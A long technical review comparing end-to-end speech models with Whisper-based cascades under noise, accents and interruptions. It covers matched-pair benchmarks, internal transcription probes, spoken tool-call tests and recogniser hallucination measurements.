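Billa tested Ultravox v0.6, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first three are open models, so Billa could pair Whisper with the language model each one uses. Four tasks depended only on the words: trivia, news topics, sentiment and multiple-choice commonsense questions. Two others, on emotion and sarcasm, also depended on tone.

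To measure agreement on individual questions, Billa used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two systems agree beyond chance. If they agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper recogniser had kappas between 0.93 and 0.98.

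On the commonsense questions, kappa rose from 0.65 with a mismatched language model to 0.78 with the matched one, so part of the apparent difference between the architectures came from the language models. Matching made little difference for Qwen2-Audio, whose kappa was between 0.54 and 0.85 on the word-based tasks.

Ultravox and its cascade also made similar errors. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, both systems had the words right, so the mistake was in how the language model classified the story. Ultravox therefore behaves almost like a cascade when sorting news stories, but less so on harder questions.

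### A ranking that reversed in noise

Billa then added babble to two of the synthetic voices at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. On sentiment, Gemini was ahead of the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B in quiet but behind it at 0 dB:

| System | Clean | Babble at 0 dB | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 80.2% | −10.2 |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B | 88.4% | 85.8% | −2.6 |

Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 points behind. Across the word-based tasks, this cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points at 0 dB. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

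None of the four speech models uses Qwen2.5-7B, so these noise figures don't come from matched pairs. They show that a system's rank in quiet can mislead a buyer, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of architecture. Billa credits the cascade's robustness to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. But VoiceBench lists Whisper as Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder too, so that training can't be the whole explanation. Billa didn't vary the accent.

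### Matched tests of a newer speech model

Jung and Choi found the opposite ranking. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a speech model, with a cascade that pairs Whisper with nearly the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each system received 1,500 questions spoken in a single synthetic voice, each with the written Korean passage it was about.

| Noise level | Speech model, exact answers | Cascade, exact answers |
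|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| 0 dB | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| −10 dB | 55.5% | 45.6% |

The speech model outscored the cascade throughout, but most of its lead at 0 dB was already present in clean audio. Compared with clean audio, the speech model lost 3.6 points there and the cascade lost 4.5. Their losses differed substantially only at −10 dB, where the speech model lost 20.6 points and the cascade 26.7.

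Jung and Choi also told the cascades' language models that the question was a transcript and might contain errors. Averaged over the noise levels, this changed the share of exact answers by less than one point for three of the four models and lowered it by 3.5 points for the other. EVA-Bench gives its cascades a similar warning, so this result makes it less likely that the warning alone protected them. But EVA-Bench also tells them to ask for clarification, which wasn't possible in Jung and Choi's test.

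Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested the same pair, and a smaller one, on short spoken commands. Each system had to turn a command into a structured output, such as an action and its details. The researchers trained both language models on the same written examples. With written commands, the two larger models then scored within 0.7 points of each other on every measure below, so the pair was well matched. The table shows their scores in clean speech, then in babble at 15 dB and 0 dB:

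| Test | Speech model (7B) | Cascade (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home commands, all details correct | 99.3 → 97.7 → 65.8 | 98.3 → 95.5 → 60.2 |
| Varied home-assistant requests, intent | 86.0 → 81.3 → 33.3 | 82.0 → 75.8 → 26.1 |
| Varied home-assistant requests, entities | 65.1 → 60.5 → 22.4 | 59.8 → 56.1 → 20.7 |
| Function calls for a commercial product | 90.2 → 89.7 → 55.3 | 89.7 → 87.0 → 44.8 |

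At 15 dB, the default in EVA-Bench, the two systems' losses differed by about 2 points at most. At 0 dB, the speech model lost 10 fewer points than the cascade on function calls but more on entities, where it lost 42.7 points and the cascade lost 39.2. Those entity losses were about two-thirds of each system's clean score.

Individual errors suggest why. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the cascade got the command wrong, while the speech model got it right. But when a user asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed "rap" correctly and the speech model wrote "rock".

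Jung and Choi worked on both studies, and both use Qwen2.5-Omni, so the second does not independently confirm the first. These studies and Billa's all used Whisper as the recogniser, so it can't explain the different rankings. The newer speech model or the different tasks could explain them. The tasks clearly affect the size of the losses. Billa's cascade lost at most 4.2 points at 0 dB, while this one lost between 38 and 56. A news story has many words that reveal its topic, but a single error can change the meaning of a two-word command.

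### Accents in speech translation

None of these matched tests varied the accent. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) did so for speech translation, comparing six speech models with twelve cascades. In one test, people read the same texts in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. From Mandarin to dialect, the estimated quality of the English translations fell by 32% to 49% for the cascades and by 14% to 28% for the five speech models tested. This favours speech models when pronunciation is unfamiliar. However, the cascades and speech models didn't use matched language models, and a Chinese dialect can differ from Standard Mandarin far more than French-accented English differs from native English.

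A test with accented English favoured cascades that used Seamless, a speech model from Meta, as the recogniser. When paired with the language model Aya, Seamless scored 91.7 for translation quality and Whisper scored 86.6, while the best speech model scored 88.5. But Seamless also led Whisper by 4.4 points on general English recordings from the same public collection, so most of its advantage may be unrelated to accents.

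### Text inside speech models

If speech models turn audio into text internally, they could make word errors similar to a speech recogniser's. A language model processes its input in layers, and at each layer every position in the input has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Billa examined these states in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio in four steps.

1. **Probes.** Billa recorded hidden states for 1,000 utterances and trained simple linear models to predict the pitch, loudness and characters from them. Loudness remained easy to recover through all the layers, while pitch became harder. In Ultravox, the share of characters that a probe could recover rose from 3% in the first layer to 20% in the last.
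2. **The logit lens.** A language model normally converts only its final hidden states into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. By the last layer that Billa examined in Ultravox, 34% of the resulting words or word pieces matched the real transcript. One phrase came out as "the House of Commons in July", although the speaker had said "April 27th 1992".
3. **A second language model.** Billa gave this recovered text to a separate copy of Llama, the language model in Ultravox. On news topics, the copy scored 88.1%, slightly more than Ultravox itself. On commonsense questions it scored only 33.1%, compared with 66.9% for Ultravox.
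4. **Erasure.** A method called LEACE removed the parts of the hidden states that predict text. Both models' accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing an equally large random part cost Ultravox between 1.5 and 11.8 points on the word-based tasks.

Billa concludes that these models depend on an internal transcription stage. The probes and the logit lens show that words are present inside the models, but the commonsense result shows that Ultravox uses much more information than the recovered text contains.

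The erasure result is harder to interpret. The sentiment task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. Billa also applied the erasure while the models were generating their replies, so it may have damaged their ability to produce text as well as their understanding of speech.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found signs of transcription in models not trained to transcribe. They had trained the models to continue sequences that switched between speech and text, such as a sentence with some words spoken and others written. In the main model, the early layers mostly represented speech, the middle layers shifted towards text, and the last few returned to speech.

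In natural recordings, the logit lens ranked the spoken word among its ten most likely candidates in at least one layer for 72% of words. This measure is generous because one appearance is enough, but other words of similar frequency appeared much less often. The effect nearly vanished in a model trained on speech and text without the mixed sequences, so it depends on how the model is trained.

A lens can also pick up words from the written prompt rather than the audio. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) controls for this by swapping the recording and keeping the prompt the same. Billa's readings of Qwen2-Audio covered the prompt as well as the audio, so they are weaker evidence of transcription than the Ultravox readings.

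None of this settles which architecture should be more robust. A speech model that transcribes internally can still keep details that a cascade discards, such as pitch or the fact that two letters were almost equally likely, but it may not use them. Removing pitch and loudness from Ultravox lowered its accuracy on emotion and sarcasm, which can both depend on tone, by only about 3 to 4 points.

### Different errors on clean audio

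Speech models and cascades can fail in different ways even when the audio is clean. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, put difficult questions to 12 voice systems and used GPT-5 to classify the wrong answers. Streaming speech models such as GPT-realtime tended to give fluent, complete answers that were wrong. The study's only cascade more often made unsupported factual claims, contradicted itself or missed the point of the question.

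The cascade was unusual because one language model worked out the answer and another put it into spoken form. Some of the contradictions arose between these two stages, so those contradictions may not be typical of cascades. Although Lin and colleagues don't present the comparison as a controlled experiment, it is a reason to check each system's errors in quiet conditions before attributing a fluent wrong answer or a contradiction to noise.

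### What a single answer leaves out

In most of these tests, a system that misses a few words can still choose the right topic or option. A voice agent that has to find a booking by its code can tolerate fewer mistakes. Choi and colleagues did test function calls, but their test ended with the model's output, so there was no database to return "not found" and prompt another attempt. Results for spoken tool calls also vary by model, and neither architecture was always better in *From Text to Voice* (2026).

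Single-answer tests also don't measure how noise affects timing. The researchers supply a complete recording, so no detector has to decide whether a pause is the end of the question. Choi and colleagues' larger speech model took 0.88 seconds per request and their cascade took 1.11, but neither figure includes the time needed to detect, in background noise, that a caller has finished speaking.

These systems also cannot check what they heard with the speaker. The scoring here would count a request to repeat a detail as a wrong answer, but would accept a lucky guess.

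## Spoken tool calls and recovery from misheard details

Tests of spoken tool calls resemble a phone call more than quiz questions do, because the system has to choose a function and fill in exact details. In the most controlled of these tests, moderate noise had little effect on one speech model, but the noise was probably too mild to reveal differences between good and bad systems. Most of these tests end once the system proposes a tool call, so they don't test whether it can recover from a misheard detail.

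### From a written request to a spoken one

The method in *From Text to Voice*, by researchers at the business-phone company Dialpad, starts with written tests that already have correct answers. The researchers kept the requests, tools and answers, and changed only the form in which a request reached the model:

1. They took 313 requests from Confetti, a test of choosing a function and filling in its details, and 300 from When2Call, a test of deciding whether to call a tool at all.
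2. They had three speech synthesisers, two from Google and one from OpenAI, read each request in a female and a male voice, which gave six spoken versions.
3. For the noisy versions, they added recordings of places such as cars, buses, cafés and kitchens at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB.
4. They gave the audio and a list of tools to speech models and compared each model's response with the correct one.

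Confetti requires the function's name and any numbers to match the correct answer exactly. A separate model, AlignScore, scores how well text such as names and places agrees with that answer, and it can give partial credit. A surname with one wrong letter might earn some credit, even though a real system might find no booking under it. Confetti doesn't run the tools, unlike EVA-Bench, where Bogavelli and colleagues check the final database.

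Confetti presents only the caller's latest request as speech. The model receives the earlier conversation as text, so it can't mishear a name or date that the caller has already given. On a real call, noise could affect every turn.

The researchers tested seven speech models without added noise. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live scored highest on Confetti, at 70.4%, but came fourth on When2Call, where GPT-Realtime-1.5 led.

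### Noise that hid few words

The researchers ran the noise test only on Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model. They report that its accuracy fell only modestly as the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 20 dB to 5 dB.

The noise may have been too mild to show much else. The researchers also ran the audio through Whisper, which had these word error rates:

| Synthesiser | No added noise | 20 dB | 5 dB |
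|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.75% | 7.33% | 7.15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.93% | 8.17% | 8.19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.38% | 4.19% | 4.34% |

Whisper made almost the same number of errors at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB and 20 dB, and slightly fewer at 5 dB for one synthesiser, even though the noise at 5 dB has about 32 times as much power relative to the speech. Nearly all the increase in errors comes between no noise and the faintest noise. This odd pattern would make sense if the noisy sets contained harder requests than the clean set. Two of the researchers also listened to 300 clips and judged that 97.7% of the clean ones and 94.3% of the noisy ones kept the content of the request.

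The researchers tested one model, no cascade and nothing below 5 dB, so their flat result can't be used to rank systems or architectures. The large losses may start below 5 dB, since both systems in Choi and colleagues' function-call test lost far more at 0 dB than at 15 dB.

Vague wording hurt performance far more than this noise did. When the Dialpad researchers replaced names and dates with phrases such as "this airport", Qwen3-Omni's score on written requests fell from 62.2% to 37.6%, even though the earlier conversation still contained the missing details.

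### One model with three kinds of input

The researchers also gave three models the same Confetti requests as text, as speech and as a transcript from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe. The transcript set-up is equivalent to a speech pipeline without speech output. Because each model handles all three inputs, the comparison avoids a problem with most tests of pipelines against end-to-end models, which is that the two systems use different language models.

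| Model | Original text | Speech | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

Without added noise, speech and transcript scores differ by at most 1.5 points, or about five requests out of 313, so neither input has a clear advantage. Repeating this comparison in noise would directly test the effect of architecture, but the researchers didn't do so.

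The choice of synthetic voice mattered more for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which scored 64.0% with an OpenAI voice called Ash, the same as on written text, but 54.0% with a Google voice called Orus. The researchers chose neither voice for its accent. That ten-point gap is about as large as the average cascade's drop with EVA-Bench's French-accented caller, so changing the voice alone can lower a system's score as much as an accent appears to. Scores varied less across the six voices for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, by 4.2 points, and for Qwen3-Omni, by 2.6.

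When a model got a request exactly right as text but wrong as audio, the most common fault was a wrong value in the right field, such as a misheard name. This accounted for 57% of these failures for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In another 26% to 37%, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool.

Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with mishearing, since the models' replies vary at random from one run to the next. Qwen3-Omni had 329 such failures in 1,878 spoken requests (17.5%), but its average score was only 1.8 points lower in speech than in text. Many other requests must therefore have gone better in speech, although partial credit makes the two figures hard to compare exactly.

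### Cloned voices and real recordings

Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger noise in *Audio2Tool*, which contains 30,000 requests to cars, smart homes and wearable devices. The speech is synthetic, with voices cloned from a pool of 330 real speakers chosen partly for their variety of accents. The paper doesn't give separate scores for each accent, so the test doesn't measure the effect of accents.

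The researchers added babble, mechanical hum and sudden sounds to finished synthetic speech, so they can compare each noisy request with a clean copy. They tested each type of noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 5 and −5 dB. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the speech. They report that performance fell significantly as they added noise.

They also ran text models on the original wording, which gives a second kind of matched comparison. The table shows how often selected systems chose the right tool and got every detail exactly right. The spoken requests in the main test already include some background noise.

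| System | Direct commands | Mid-sentence corrections | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text + Qwen3 8B | 85.6% | 46.8% | 28.7% |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | 78.1% | 34.5% | 20.1% |
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | 87.9% | 44.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (speech model) | 79.5% | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (speech model) | 92.4% | 24.8% | 16.3% |

Qwen3 8B scored 7.5 points lower on commands such as "Open the trunk" when it was given Whisper's transcript instead of the words actually spoken. It scored 12.3 points lower on requests that the speaker corrects halfway, such as changing an alarm from 7 to 8. In these requests, the recogniser has to get two similar values right.

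Neither architecture did best on every type of request. Qwen3-Omni-30B was the best at direct commands but far behind on corrections, where it chose the right tool 81.5% of the time but often got the details wrong. The cascades and the speech models use different language models, so these scores can't isolate the effect of architecture. The exact-match rule may also be too strict in places. On simple commands with a value, such as setting a temperature, no text model scored above 12.3%, even when given the exact words.

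*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 3,842 speech recordings that people made with AI glasses. Its tasks include calling tools, answering questions and ignoring speech meant for someone else. Real-time speech models were right only 29% to 59% of the time on these tasks, and outdoor noise severely lowered their accuracy.

These recordings are more realistic than speech with noise added by software, since people tend to raise their voices on a loud street and the glasses pick up their movements. But because the noise was present while people spoke, there is no clean copy of each utterance for comparison. Outdoor and indoor recordings may also differ in speaker or request, so the outdoor loss is less certain than one measured in a matched test.

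### Other people's voices

One part of Audio2Tool tests competing speech. For example, the user might say "Navigate home" while another person or a radio is heard asking for a different temperature. Whisper with Gemma 3 27B did best, but it got only 15.7% of these requests exactly right. The best speech model got 12.4%. The pipeline's lead is surprising because Whisper's transcript doesn't label who is speaking. Whisper may have left out the second voice in some clips, or the larger language model may have been better at picking out which command to follow.

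Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, tested five speech models on about 2,000 synthetic clips in which a second person cuts in. In one example, someone asks whether to order the new pasta and a companion says to get the usual. A model that mistakes the two voices for one will respond as if the first person had changed their mind. Lee and colleagues kept only clips that Whisper transcribed without error, so unclear words are unlikely to explain the models' failures.

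The models' handling of interruptions matched the researchers' rules in only 19% to 24% of clips, but the models hadn't been given those rules, which are one reasonable policy among several. GPT-4o-audio matched them in 21% of clips, yet an AI judge rated its helpfulness 4.06 out of 5. The low rates may therefore overstate the practical harm.

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to handle interruptions, using examples of both interruptions and ordinary requests, and its score rose from 24% to 82%. But when a single speaker said something that sounded like an interruption, the model wrongly responded as if there were two people in 67% of clips. It relied on the words interrupters tend to use rather than on a change of voice. After the researchers added examples with the same words in one voice, this error fell to 16%, while the score on actual interruptions stayed about the same,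 at 83%. On 100 real recordings, the score rose from 17% to 60%.

Instructions alone helped much less. The untrained model reached only 37% even when the researchers told it that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker.

An ordinary transcript doesn't show whether one person or two spoke, so a cascade would need some other way to separate the speakers, such as a recogniser that labels them. Using several microphones could also help, since their audio carries clues about where a sound comes from. In *WearVox*, such audio made a speech model better at ignoring background speech and more robust to noise.

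### TRACE and the parcel for Oak Street

Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE for following a misheard detail through to its consequences. They had not tested it on real systems when they published it, and all the results in their example are invented. The name stands for its five steps:

- **Task:** Define the caller's goal, the actions that the agent must not take, and the limits on time and turns.
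- **Recording:** Choose the original speech and mark the words that matter.
- **Acoustics:** Alter a copy of the recording and check what information remains in it.
- **Comparison:** Run the same agent on both versions, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings.
- **Effects:** Score the result, any forbidden actions, any recovery and the extra work for the caller.

In the example, a caller asks an agent to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. The altered copy has silence in place of "fifteen", and nothing else in the conversation gives the number. The agent must not place a wrong order, even if it cancels it later, and must not order before it has the number from the caller. Ivry and colleagues imagine ten recordings, each run in both versions:

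| What happens | Original calls | Calls without the number | Right order at the end | Forbidden action | Extra caller turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders correctly at once | 9 | 0 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Agent orders wrongly, caller objects, agent replaces the order | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Agent asks, caller answers, agent orders correctly | 0 | 6 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Agent asks, caller gives up | 0 | 2 | No | No | 1 |
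| Agent guesses "fifteen" and orders | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

A call succeeds only if it ends with the right order and includes no forbidden action. By this definition, successful calls fall from nine to six. Calls with a wrong action rise from one to two, and the average number of extra turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

A tester who looked only at the final order would see a smaller loss, from ten correct orders to eight. This check would miss the wrong order that the agent later replaced, even though a courier might already be on the way to the wrong house. A strict database comparison could catch the wrong order if it stays on record after being cancelled, but not if cancelling deletes it. The lucky guesses leave the same records as correct orders, so to find them the tester has to check whether the agent had the number before it acted.

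Extra turns can be a sign of better behaviour. If the agent had asked those two callers for the number instead of guessing, and they had answered, the average number of extra turns would have risen to 1.0 and the number of successful calls to eight. A high recovery rate can also be misleading, because TRACE doesn't count guesses as attempts to get the number. The rate is 75% here because six of the eight attempts succeeded, but an agent that guessed nine times and asked once could have a rate of 100%.

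Part of the loss depends on which simulated callers the tester has set in advance to give up when the agent asks a question. If both impatient callers had answered, success would have fallen only from nine to eight. TRACE keeps each caller's patience the same in both versions, but a realistic estimate of the loss also needs a realistic share of impatient callers.

Ten pairs would be too few for a real test. Even if three recordings went from success to failure and none went from failure to success, a paired sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

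In the example, the caller's reply has no added noise, which makes recovery easier than it would be in a loud café. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that noisy replies could cause failures that such a test would miss. If the street number is still audible but the agent gets it wrong, they suggest that developers could try filtering out noise and other voices. If the number is missing, they suggest that asking for it directly may work better than asking the caller to repeat everything.

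### Asking for what is missing

An agent has to recognise that a detail is missing before it can ask for it. The When2Call results in *From Text to Voice* suggest that some models are too quick to call tools. Qwen3-Omni made the right choice in 92.7% of cases that needed a tool call but in only 43.9% of those that didn't, some of which needed a follow-up question instead. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

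Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested this more directly with recordings from two collections, one of short conversations and one of longer, harder audio. For each recording, they made one version with noise over the words that held the answer and another with noise over an unimportant word such as "the". A response to the first, unanswerable version scored 1 point for identifying the gap and asking for the missing information, 0.5 for a general refusal and 0 for anything else. The table shows each model's accuracy on answerable recordings, then the average of these repair scores as a percentage.

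| Model | Short: correct | Short: repair | Long: correct | Long: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3% | 3.1% | 51.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 10.1% |

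A model that answers well doesn't necessarily ask good questions when details are missing. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the short questions correctly but almost never indicated that an answer was missing. In one example, the researchers covered the name of a speaker's favourite city, and the models named another city.

The test may understate how well these models would handle missing words on a call. They received the question as text and the conversation as audio, and were told to answer with no hint that they could ask questions. The missing words could also have been spoken by someone in the recording, whom the model couldn't question. It would then be reasonable for the model to say that the audio doesn't contain the answer, but that response may earn only half a point.

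Huang and colleagues also found that covering a longer stretch around the answer improved most models' combined score for answering and repair. Longer gaps seem easier to notice than brief ones. A misheard "fifty" may be even harder to notice, because it leaves no gap and sounds like a plausible house number. Asking the models to write a transcript first gave only small and inconsistent improvements.

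After asking a well-timed question, the agent still has to understand the reply, replace the wrong value and complete the task. *Pardon?* does not test these steps. In τ-Voice, agents had callers spell their names letter by letter and still failed to log some of them in.

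## Speech recognisers under accent and noise

In EVA-Bench, the cascades whose speech recognisers got more key entities right also completed more tasks. When recognisers were tested on their own, most coped well with distorted but clearly read English, but a few made around ten times as many errors under one distortion.

### What WildASR changes in the audio

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built WildASR, a test of seven recognisers on recordings of people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It covers where people speak, who they are and what they say. For the first of these, the researchers took read sentences and spontaneous conversations and altered copies of them in five ways:

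- **Reverberation:** simulated rooms in which a sound takes 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fall by 60 decibels.
- **Distance:** a simulated microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker.
- **Telephone compression:** either G.711 or GSM, an older mobile phone format.
- **Noise gaps:** three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds.
- **Clipping:** flattened peaks, as when speech is too loud for the microphone.

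None of these plays café noise during the speech. The noise gaps lengthen the pauses but leave the words clear, so WildASR doesn't measure how recognisers handle the 15 dB background noise in EVA-Bench and τ-Voice.

### Losses on read and conversational speech

The table shows word error rates on the read English sentences, in per cent:

| Recogniser | Original | Reverberation | Distance | G.711 | GSM | Noise gaps | Clipping |
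|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 48.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Nova 2 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 71.0 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 60.4 |
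| *Average* | 4.1 | 9.5 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

Distance and clipping each add almost 12 points to the error rate on average, but most of that comes from Nova 2. For the other six recognisers, distance adds an average of 2.8 points and clipping 4.4. The average loss from G.711 also comes mostly from one recogniser, Qwen2-Audio, whose error rate rises by 42.5 points, while no other recogniser's rises by more than 0.6. A weakness like Qwen2-Audio's might not appear in an agent's robustness gap in EVA-Bench or τ-Voice, because even their clean calls use telephone audio.

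The two EVA-Bench cascades that lost the most with accent and noise together both use Nova-3, the successor to Nova 2, as their recogniser. This may be a coincidence, because the versions and the distortions both differ.

Conversations were harder to recognise. The average error rate on unaltered English conversations was 19.9%, and noise gaps raised it to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean, where Tay and colleagues count characters instead of words, noise gaps raised it from just under 20% to about 140%. An error rate can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors, so the recognisers must have produced a lot of text that wasn't in the speech. The same gaps added only 2.5 percentage points for read English and 10.3 for Chinese conversations.

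A caller in a café who reads out a code in groups leaves similar pauses, filled with background noise. If an agent's voice activity detection removes those pauses before transcription, the recogniser may avoid some of these errors. People who transcribed WildASR samples had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the recordings were mostly intelligible.

### Accented speakers

On 1,000 short clips of accented English, the recognisers' error rates ranged from 2.2% for Scribe V1 to 6.8% for Qwen2-Audio. The average was 4.3%, close to the 4.1% on the unaltered read sentences. The similar averages don't prove that accents are harmless, because the two sets have different speakers and texts. About a quarter of the accented clips have Canadian or Australian accents, and most people with those accents grew up speaking English. The clips also come from a high-quality collection made for speech synthesis,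 so they are probably clearer than a phone call.

The effect was larger in other recordings. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which Whisper and commercial recognisers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had higher error rates for people who learned English as a second language than for native speakers.

Regional accents of Mandarin caused far more errors in WildASR. Six of the seven recognisers had error rates between 37.9% and 62.5%. Qwen2-Audio, the worst on accented English, had a rate of only 7.5%, perhaps because its training included more varieties of Chinese. Some of the errors may also depend on the wording of the request for a transcript. Across ten versions of the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate had a standard deviation of 13.7 points on accented Mandarin, but at most 0.6 points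 on any English speaker group.

In English, children were much harder to transcribe than accented adults. Error rates on their speech ranged from 18.2% to 29.4%.

### Words that nobody said

Many recognisers produce a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from both the sound and the text so far. When the sound is unclear or stops, they can follow patterns learned from text and add fluent text that the speaker never said.

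To test this, Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word and compared the transcripts with the words that remained. One English recording ended after "so Putin took the". A recogniser completed the phrase with "measure of the West" and added a clause about what Putin had decided. Clipped audio peaks also caused invented text, such as "I'm with breast" for "ah yeah". For a clip containing only "Yeah", the output was an apology for being unable to listen to audio files.

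The researchers measured invented meaning separately from word errors, with a hallucination error rate. The ranges below cover all seven recognisers in English:

| Recording | Word error rate | Hallucination error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 10.6–38.1% | 6.1–12.4% |
| Shorter than six words | 38.7–73.9% | 20.5–38.5% |

Word error rates exaggerate the problem for very short clips, since one unusual spelling of "hmm" counts as a 100% error rate. But the hallucination rates are also high, and short answers such as "yes" and "no" often decide what an agent does next. Tay and colleagues give the example of "no I can" becoming "no I can't", a single word error that reverses the meaning.

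Turn detection can create the same kind of fragment, as Pipecat's detector did when it split the haulier's lines in the freight experiment. If a recogniser finishes a fragment with invented words, the language model receives them with nothing to distinguish them from the caller's own.

### Graded severity and normalised losses

When Tay and colleagues increased the reverberation for Qwen2-Audio, its overall error rate rose gradually, but its 90th-percentile error rate, which only the worst tenth of recordings exceed, rose faster. They suggest using the point where the 90th-percentile rate starts to rise more steeply as a practical limit, because a few disastrous transcripts can ruin calls while the average error rate still looks acceptable.

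*Speech Robust Bench* varies noise more systematically, adding environmental recordings at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. EVA-Bench's 15 dB falls between the two noisiest of these levels.

The benchmark has 114 scenarios, and some do much more damage to the sound than others. To average across them, its creators divide each loss by an estimate of difficulty:

normalised loss = (error rate in the scenario − clean error rate) / difficulty

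The difficulty score comes from two programs that predict how people would rate the sound quality. Across scenarios, it has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. A recogniser's loss is divided by this score, which the published figures imply is treated as a percentage, so the same loss counts for more on easy audio. For example, a loss of 4 points would become 4 / 0.25 = 16 in faint noise with a difficulty of 25, but 4 / 0.80 = 5 in loud noise with a difficulty of 80.

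Normalising divides every recogniser's loss in a given scenario by the same number, so it can't change their ranking in that scenario, but it can change the ranking of their averages. It can also magnify accent losses, because an accent may barely affect the sound quality, which makes the divisor small. The error rate of Nvidia's Canary was 205 points higher on accented Spanish than on clean Spanish, which became a normalised loss of 700. That one figure raised its Spanish average from about 24 to 120. The accented speech comes from volunteers' recordings and the clean speech from audiobooks, so the accent losses don't come from matched comparisons.

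The benchmark's model scores are now mainly of historical interest. Whisper large-v2 was the most robust in English, with an average normalised loss of 13.0. Canary, which led a public leaderboard for accuracy at the time, came fifth for robustness, at 17.5. On accented English, Whisper large-v2 had a normalised loss of 11.2, compared with 60.6 for the large version of the older wav2vec 2.0. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the amount of training data made little difference.

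### Similar word error rates, different values

*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (FLybot1050, Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 300 recordings of people speaking English in workplace situations. The recordings contain 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers, email addresses and file paths.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Values recovered | Values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
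| Whisper large-v3 | About 10% | 87.31% | 188 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | About 10% | 78.81% | 314 |

Parakeet lost two-thirds more values than Whisper. If a task needed three values and errors were independent, Whisper would get all three right about 67% of the time and Parakeet about 49%.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. An email address spelled out in words counts as recoverable if it is unambiguous. This rule is sensible for a cascade because the cascade's own language model can convert the words into an address, but the score does not account for errors in that conversion.

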